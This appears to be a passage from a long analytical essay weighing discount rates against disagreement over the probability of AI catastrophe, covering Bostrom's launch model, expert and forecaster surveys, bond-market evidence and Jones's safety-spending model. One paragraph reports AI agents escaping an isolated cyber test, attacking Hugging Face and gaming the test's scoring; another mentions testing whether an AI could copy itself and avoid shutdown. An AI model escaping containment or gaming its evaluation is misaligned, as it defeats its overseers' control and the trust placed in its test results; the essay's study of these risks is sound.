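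Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, past generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. This is a serious problem for the model when ρ is zero, because a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years would then justify a 97% chance of death. Discounting at 3% raises the chance of success needed for a launch to 56%, though many people would still find that far too low.

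Häggström doubts that people's real preferences are anything like this. He expects that most would be baffled by an offer to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, and people may not have settled views about such an unfamiliar choice. Bostrom agrees that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. To allow for this, he uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth less than the one before. This changes the results only modestly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, ρ is 3% and life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation.

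The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The paper doesn't discuss consent. When a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that an analysis can help people weigh the options without settling who should decide.

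People also have very different amounts to lose, and discounting makes the differences larger. With ρ at zero, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of 99% for people with 10 years left to live and 96% for people with 60 years left. At 3%, the limits are 76% and 34%. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date for the old, the sick and the poor is generally earlier than for the young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date for everyone. This follows from his assumptions, but it would expose young people to a risk that they should refuse on the same assumptions.

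The people who make the decision may be more willing to take risks than any of these groups. Growiec and Prettner expect it to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk and who may feel pressure from competitors. Their model represents such people with low values of η. A planner with an η of 1 accepts far more risk than one with an η of 1.5, so leaving the decision to these leaders could matter more than any plausible change in ρ.

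Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and gives good reasons. Nobody can set the date of a launch, and a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries, shift it into military programmes, or become permanent. Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for speed while avoiding responsibility for the conclusion. A commenter predicted that people would quote the paper to argue for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The disclaimer describes the model fairly, since the model has no term for these side effects. It is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards the technology and pause near the end, because that plan works only if developers who have just won a race are willing to stop.

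## What people doubt when they doubt the probability of AI catastrophe

Premise 5 is that estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ far more than discount factors do. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the present value of a benefit by 1.6 if it comes in ten years and by 4.2 if it comes in thirty. The premise holds only if informed people's probability estimates differ by clearly more than these factors.

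### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for its 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

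AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 it ran a months-long tournament in which both groups estimated the risk of extinction and tried to persuade each other. In late spring 2026 it asked a newer panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr reports the median answers in its summary of a Bloomberg article.

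| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | None | 10% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | Spring 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
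| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |

These rows measure different things. Only the AI Impacts question covers both kinds of AI catastrophe, mass death and permanent loss of control. But it has no deadline, so using the answer in a discounted calculation requires guessing when the catastrophe would come. The 2026 panel's question had deadlines, but it included events that kill far fewer than the 5 billion people in Shulman and Thornley's definition, and it left out any takeover that kills few people.

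The researchers' median estimate rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while their mean hardly moved. A fairly small number of changed answers could have caused the median's rise, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and only 51% of answers were 10% or higher when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question.

Superforecasters have changed even less. In the 2022 tournament they put the chance of AI killing 10% of people by 2100 at about 2.1%, and the 2026 panel put it at 2.4%. The experts' median fell from about 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, but the two panels had different members, so the drop doesn't show that any particular expert became less worried.

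The 2026 medians make premise 5 look doubtful. For 2050, the experts' median is 2.3 times the superforecasters'. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the value of preventing a catastrophe in 2050 by 3.2. That multiplier is smaller if the catastrophe could come earlier, but choosing a discount rate still matters about as much as choosing which group to believe.

The premise is much better supported when we compare individuals. Among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, a quarter put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, at least a 48-fold difference within one group. Switching between discount rates of 2% and 7% would make a 48-fold difference only for a benefit about 80 years away.

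Some people who have worked at AI companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 50%, with no stated deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports an estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The superforecasters' median for a much smaller catastrophe by 2030 was 0.1%.

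### Who answers these surveys

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take the 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it recruited. In 2023, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but people worried about AI may still have been more willing to reply.

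Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was around 50%. The lab researchers are a selected group too. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed Irving as part of a series that also included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the risk at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and ended up with disproportionately many safety staff, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

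A figure can also spread without new evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, but warns that their answers are not independent judgments because they probably reflect training data that includes the surveys.

### Four doubts behind a low estimate

People can reject a high estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe because they doubt that powerful AI will come soon, that it would be catastrophic if it came, that any such estimate is meaningful, or that policy could lower the risk. These doubts affect the expected benefit of a safety programme differently.

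Take an invented country where a catastrophe in ten years would cost $100 trillion, and a programme that costs $8 billion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in ten years, a 10% chance that such AI would cause the catastrophe, and that the programme removes 1% of that danger. Then

Δp = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000

and the programme is worth $50 billion before discounting. The table changes one belief at a time.

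| Belief | Benefit at 2% | Benefit at 7% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | $41 billion | $25 billion |
| The AI would arrive in 40 years instead of ten | $23 billion | $3.3 billion |
| The chance that such AI is catastrophic is 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $0.25 billion |
| That chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% | $21 billion | $13 billion |
| The programme removes 0.01% of the danger | $0.4 billion | $0.25 billion |

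Of the four doubts, only doubt about timing changes the discount factor. Someone who expects the AI in 40 years should still buy the programme at a discount rate of 2% but not at 7%, so the rate decides the matter for them. Premise 5 presents disputes about probability and discounting as alternatives, but a person who says "not soon" is taking part in both.

Timing is also very uncertain. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave 2042 as the median date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two answers differ so much. A delay of 56 years divides a benefit by about 3 at a 2% discount rate and by about 44 at 7%.

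Several critics doubted the severity of the threat in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew news coverage of extinction. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus to wipe out humanity. He explains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making one takes the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and he thinks an attempt would more likely fail. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a report in which researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. They added that this could change if militaries build AI into decisions about using those weapons.

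These are good reasons to lower an estimate of the probability of mass death, at least for AI close to today's. They bear much less on whether people could permanently lose control to an AI that didn't need to kill them.

Doubt about whether policy works can reduce the benefit as much as doubt about severity, but few surveys cover it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If current trends continue, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With practical safety measures, five risks were above 10% and all were above 5%. So the experts think policy helps but leaves a lot of danger. But they counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so their answers don't show how much the same measures would reduce the chance of extinction.

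Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that slower AI progress would make the risk substantially lower, and both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. For the median superforecaster, that would raise the risk by 2050 from 0.88% to almost 1.8%. This difference is far larger than the 1-in-65,000 reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would need to break even. It doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown policy, though, which might fail to slow anything or might push development elsewhere.

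Researchers who take the risk seriously also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research. But when asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

A low forecast is also a poor reason not to act if it assumes that people will act. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a mission would deflect it. The probability of impact would be close to zero only because people were going to pay for the mission. A reader made this point in reply to an essay on AI forecasts, and added that AI is a harder case because companies already work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may be assuming a good deal of safety work. Unless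 forecasters state how much they assume, nobody can work out Δp from their answers.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

That essay was AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events. They object that nobody can justify one figure over another for the probability of extinction from AI, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification.

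Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgment, and the judgments in the 2022 tournament varied by a factor of more than 100. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

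Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best forecasters' track records would not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so they report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Telling which forecaster is better with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Underestimates are much easier to catch. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

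They also suspect that the people who answer lean towards high estimates. People may become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, or take up forecasting it because they worry about it. Averaging more people's answers doesn't remove a bias they share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about when advanced AI will arrive, finds similar problems with selection and wording, and notes that experts have no track record on this subject. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

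This is a strong case against treating 10% as a measurement. It doesn't follow that governments should ignore the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say so. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably make the danger worse.

The best reply is that choosing a policy requires only a judgment that the risk exceeds the policy's break-even probability, not an accurate estimate of the risk. In the example above, the $8 billion programme breaks even if the chance that powerful AI would be catastrophic is about 2% at a 2% discount rate, or about 3% at a 7% rate. A minister who is sure only that the chance lies between 5% and 50% therefore knows enough to fund the programme. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral student working on AI risk assessment recommends settling the thresholds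 for a decision first, because the probability matters only insofar as it affects specific decisions.

The reply works well for cheap measures, but it fails when the threshold falls inside the range of probabilities that a person takes seriously. Someone who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% can't tell whether it is above or below a threshold of 2% or 3%. They could average the possibilities, as the table does, and the programme would pass. But the result then depends on the weight given to each possibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can justify the weights either.

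This problem arises most often with expensive policies. Stopping AI development would give up whatever AI might do for medicine and incomes, so the probability of catastrophe at which stopping breaks even could easily fall within the range of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to restrictions of this kind, while the reply is most convincing for research budgets, so both sides could be right.

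The reply also assumes that the policy lowers the risk. If a restriction would raise it, a higher probability of catastrophe only makes the restriction worse. But Narayanan and Kapoor are not in a good position to claim that restrictions would backfire. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can forecast this risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. Englander also thought governments should check that their policies would help whether the risk is high or negligible.

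At the other extreme, a threshold can be so low that almost any imaginable danger passes it. Nobody can prove that the chance of a hostile alien landing is below one in a billion, so a policy that breaks even at that probability would be too easy to justify. An advocate therefore needs some positive reason to place AI above the threshold. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further and demands that claims about extinction be falsifiable. Few forecasts of a one-off event could be falsified in advance, including forecasts that the event won't happen.

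### Why informed people disagree

Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute made in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 22 people who were known to disagree. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

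The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But neither side changed its views much during the study, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. The institute's researchers later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

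The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also emphasises that some sceptics accept a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. So part of the dispute is about when harm would come, although the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes than the question about 2100.

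A sceptic who expects the harm in 200 years has little reason to pay for prevention now at any ordinary discount rate, since a benefit that distant retains about 2% of its value at a 2% rate and about a millionth at 7%. The argument that prevention benefits people alive today doesn't apply either, because they will all be dead by then. For this sceptic, the reason to act now depends mainly on the choice of discount rate and whether future generations count.

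In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and beat it. This is evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for a while, but weaker evidence that AI could keep control permanently or kill billions of people. A sceptic about severity could therefore accept these findings and change their estimate only a little.

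At least one well-known researcher seems to have become more worried. Paul Christiano said in September that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures predate the July attack, so we can't tell from them whether it changed the views of the median expert or superforecaster.

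### What interest rates reveal about investors' beliefs

Investors have money at stake, which may make their beliefs more informative than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high whether they thought it would go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, and with fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either such AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used a similar argument to support its estimate.

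The first part of the argument applies the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + ηg, to the whole market. If investors were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 10%, and η is 1, real rates should rise by eight percentage points. If investors expected a risk of extinction, that would add roughly the yearly hazard rate to real rates. A 70% chance of extinction within three years would add about 40 points, and a 10% chance within ten years about one. But a 5% chance spread over 25 years would add only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond prices.

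Even if the theory is right, low interest rates are strong evidence against investors expecting an AI boom or imminent death, but very weak evidence against them seeing a 5% risk over a few decades. The market evidence is mostly relevant to doubts that powerful AI will come soon.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and interest rates across countries in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster. This supports the theory for ordinary growth, but no country in the data has been through an AI boom or faced extinction.

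A more direct test is to measure how bond yields change when companies release new AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simple theory, good news about AI progress should have pushed yields up.

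In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. If all 30 releases had the average effect, the estimated yearly chance would have fallen by almost three points in total, so investors must have started with a very high estimate unless other news kept raising it. This makes the extreme-outcome reading hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. For example, AI gains might go mainly to rich people who save a lot, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

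The same pattern has also led to opposite conclusions. When an earlier version covering model releases in 2023 and 2024 appeared, the economics blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" in a post titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The 2026 version concludes that investors may take the possibility seriously, because bonds unrelated to AI move when new models come out. Both conclusions depend on how yields should move if investors believe in transformative AI, and economists disagree about that.

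In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates instead rise before the AI arrives because people compete to build up wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought cures and goods that no money can buy today, a dollar might be worth more later, and people would save more. If expecting transformative AI can push rates either way, low rates are not good evidence that investors doubt it will arrive.

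The White House based its 2023 discount rate on three decades of government bond yields. If Chow and colleagues are right that fear of extinction raises yields, the same method would gradually produce a higher rate as investors came to expect extinction. Agencies would then give less weight to preventing the catastrophe because investors thought it more likely.

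## Whether the discount rate or the probability changes the spending answer more

People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by larger multiples than the discount factors they use. But the best budget need not rise in proportion to either, so the larger disagreement may not be the one that changes spending more. Jones's 2025 paper on AI spending models both quantities along with how much risk the spending removes, which people know even less about.

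### How the model works

In the model, AI kills everyone in T years or never does. People choose what share of GDP to spend on safety each year until then, and they give no weight to future generations. Jones builds the baseline case from five inputs:

1. Without any spending, the probability of extinction is δ₀, which is 1%.
2. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk. With φ at 50%, the risk can never fall below 0.5%.
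3. Spending one full year's GDP removes a share ξ of the removable risk. With ξ at 50%, the first year's GDP removes half of it, and a second would remove half of what is left.
4. The remaining life of an average American, aged about 40, is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. If the catastrophe is ten years away, that person will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the figure to 135.
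5. The discount rate is 1% a year.

If people spend a share s of GDP every year for T years, they spend sT years' worth of GDP in total, and the risk becomes

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

They should raise s until the wellbeing they lose by giving up one more dollar equals the expected wellbeing they gain from the extra safety. Jones sets η at 2, so each further dollar they give up reduces their wellbeing by more than the one before.

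The table shows his results when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline values.

| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Catastrophe in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
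| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than in the baseline when safety work is much less effective, because people get little for their money, and also when it is much more effective, because they don't need to spend as much.

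Jones doesn't vary the discount rate. Raising it from 1% to 7% in his equations cuts baseline spending from 15.8% to 9.6% of GDP, a slightly smaller drop than halving the probability causes. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the same increase cuts spending from 10.2% to 3.0%. Counting one future generation nearly doubles baseline spending, a larger change than the discount rate makes.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, φ from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but 13% of runs still gave zero. He kept the discount rate at 1% throughout,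 so the simulations don't measure how much it affects optimal spending.

### The risk below which the model spends nothing

People in the model should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it is expected to save. In its exact form, Jones's condition for this is

T × ln[1/(1 − ξ)] × φ × δ₀ × D × V < 1

where D is the discount factor and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. In the baseline, the left-hand side is 10 × 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.90 × 135, or about 4.2. The risk would therefore have to be 4.2 times smaller, at about 0.24%, before the best budget became zero. Jones doesn't publish this threshold or the others below, which come from putting his baseline inputs into the condition.

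| Yearly discount rate | Threshold, catastrophe in 10 years | Threshold, catastrophe in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 7% | 0.42% | 0.62% |

A longer wait gives people more years in which to buy safety, but it also means more discounting and fewer years of life left to protect. At a 1% discount rate, the extra years of spending matter more, so the threshold falls slightly, while at 7% the discounting matters more.

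Raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% raises the threshold by a factor of 1.8 if the catastrophe is ten years away and 3.2 if it is twenty years away. The risk and the discount factor appear in the model only multiplied together, so raising the rate has the same effect on the budget as dividing the risk by that factor. For a 1% risk, this is like learning that the risk is actually 0.56% in the ten-year case, or 0.32% in the twenty-year case. Among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper-quartile estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was at least 48 times the lower-quartile estimate. By this measure, probability matters far more than the discount rate.

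### A cost missing from the equations

The thresholds are probably much too low, because the model seems to undercount the consumption people give up. T appears in the condition because spending for T years produces T times as much safety as spending for one. But people also give up consumption in each of those years, and the equations include only one year of that loss.

Jones says in slides from August 2025 that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending costs more than three times what it is worth, even without discounting. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, for a risk reduction worth about $33,000.

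Jones's rougher argument for spending 5% of GDP a year doesn't have this problem. He takes the $100,000 a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over two decades. But this assumes the money removes the whole risk, whereas in his baseline no amount can remove more than half.

Charging people for every year of spending multiplies each threshold by T. For a catastrophe in ten years, the thresholds become about 2.4% at a 1% discount rate and 4.2% at a 7% rate. For a catastrophe in twenty years, they become about 3.9% and 12%. Discounting the later years of spending as well would lower the thresholds at the 7% rate to about 3% for ten years and 7% for twenty, but would lower those at the 1% rate only slightly. Jones's baseline risk of 1% is below all of these thresholds, so the baseline budget would be zero. The averages in his simulations would also fall, and more simulations would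 give a budget of zero.

The August slides use the same condition. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the version in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. With the baseline inputs, that conclusion doesn't hold once people pay for every year of spending. It could still be right if safety spending works much better than in the baseline.

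### For whom the discount rate decides

Under Jones's original condition, the discount rate changes whether to spend anything only for people who think the risk is very low, between 0.20% and 0.62% for a catastrophe 20 years away. The superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% falls in that range, but it covers extinction at any time before 2100. If only a quarter of that risk fell within the next 20 years, that portion would be below the threshold at both discount rates. The AI researchers' medians of 5% and 10% are far above both thresholds.

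When every year of spending is counted, the range moves up to the probabilities that many AI researchers give. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects the danger in ten years should spend something whether the discount rate is 1% or 7%. If they expect it in twenty years, they should spend at 1% but not at 7%. In that case the discount rate decides whether to act, and premise 4 is false. On these inputs, the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who gave a 0.12% chance by 2100, should spend nothing at either rate. Someone who sees a 20% chance within ten years should spend a lot at both.

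The probability usually affects the budget more than the discount rate does, but the discount rate can still be decisive for moderately worried people who expect the danger in two decades rather than one. Shulman and Thornley's break-even dates follow the same pattern for their package.

These comparisons assume each person has a single probability in mind. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions this in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his slides on the paper. He lists several ways surveyed researchers might misjudge the risk, including a tendency to pull very small probabilities towards the middle of the scale. That would make the true median lower than 5%.

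Lashkari also suggests that people may be averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the odds as well as the danger itself. In one standard model, such people consider every probability they find plausible and choose the action with the best worst case. If they are unsure only about the size of the risk, they act on the highest plausible figure and spend more. But if they also think it possible that the risk is high and spending does nothing to reduce it, that is the worst case at every level of spending, so under this rule they spend nothing.

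### How much risk the money removes

Researchers have at least surveyed people about the probability of catastrophe. Jones's values for φ and ξ are guesses, so his ranges for them are wide. In a talk recorded in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he called the effect of another billion dollars on the probability "a tricky question". In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he describes the simple value-of-life argument as incomplete because it ignores effectiveness, though he thinks the intuition is correct.

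The guess about how well spending reduces the risk matters as much as the probability. In the zero-spending condition, halving φ has the same effect as halving the risk. Lowering ξ from 50% to 20% roughly triples the ten-year threshold, a larger effect than raising the discount rate from 1% to 7%. If a year's GDP removed only 1% of the removable risk, then under the condition as Jones wrote it, spending nothing would be optimal unless the risk were above about 16%.

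People's assumptions about effectiveness can also differ as widely as their probabilities. Shulman and Thornley assume that less than $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 points. US GDP is more than $31 trillion, according to a Stanford business school article on Jones's work (Gilson 2026), so a cut of 0.1 points would cost about $12 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package goes to pandemics, which may be easier to prevent, but neither figure comes from measuring what AI safety spending has achieved.

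Jones's formula also makes the first billion dollars only slightly more effective than the average billion in a year's GDP, which may not be true of real safety research. Jones guessed in the San Francisco talk that the world spends about $1 billion a year on AI safety, and at that level there could still be cheap, useful work to do. There might also be too few capable researchers to make good use of a much larger budget.

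He now mostly defends a smaller figure of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, which he calls easy to justify. Over ten years it would cost about $2,900 per American. With Jones's value of $7.5 million for a life in ten years' time, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.043 percentage points at a 1% discount rate, or 0.077 points at 7%. If the risk is 1%, breaking even means removing about 4% of it at the lower rate and 8% at the higher. At the baseline effectiveness, the spending would remove only about 1%. So the $100 billion is easy to justify for someone who thinks the first dollars are several times as effective as in the baseline, or that the risk is well above 1%.

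Spending could also do harm. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys and noted that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

It may also be wrong to treat safety as a separate budget item. Lashkari doubts that people can choose how much to spend on it without also choosing how fast to develop AI, since most published proposals for reducing the risk affect development too. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, goes further in *i think we will be ok*. He says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable economically.

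Gans's claim is too strong if safety research can achieve anything by itself. But to the extent that he is right, the main loss from pursuing safety is the growth and medical progress that people give up by waiting. Jones's model leaves out that loss because it takes future income as given. The choice is then closer to Bostrom's question of when to launch, where a higher discount rate can favour either waiting or going ahead.

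### Whether the value of a life should stay fixed

In the thresholds at 7%, remaining life is still worth 135 years of consumption for a catastrophe ten years away and 90 for one twenty years away. This is right if 7% is the return the money could earn elsewhere, because a government's investment returns don't change what people will pay for safety.

Holding the VSL fixed is less clearly right if 7% represents people's own impatience. Someone with a pure time preference of 7% also discounts the years they would live after the danger had passed. Thirty more years are worth about 26 undiscounted years at 1%, but only about 13 at 7%. If the value of a single year stays fixed instead of the VSL, the thresholds under Jones's condition at 7% rise to about 0.85% for a catastrophe in ten years and 1.0% for one in twenty. Moving from 1% to 7% then raises the threshold by factors of 3.6 and 5.2, instead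 of 1.8 and 3.2. These factors are still much smaller than the 48-fold spread in probabilities.

But what people actually pay for safety already reflects their impatience, so keeping the VSL fixed fits the evidence better.

Those payments are for small cuts in individual risk, not for preventing extinction. In a published comment on the paper (*Existential AI risk*, 2025), Judith Chevalier accepts its main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she points out that Jones has to value extinction as the sum of many separate deaths, and that nobody has shown society would pay that much to prevent it.

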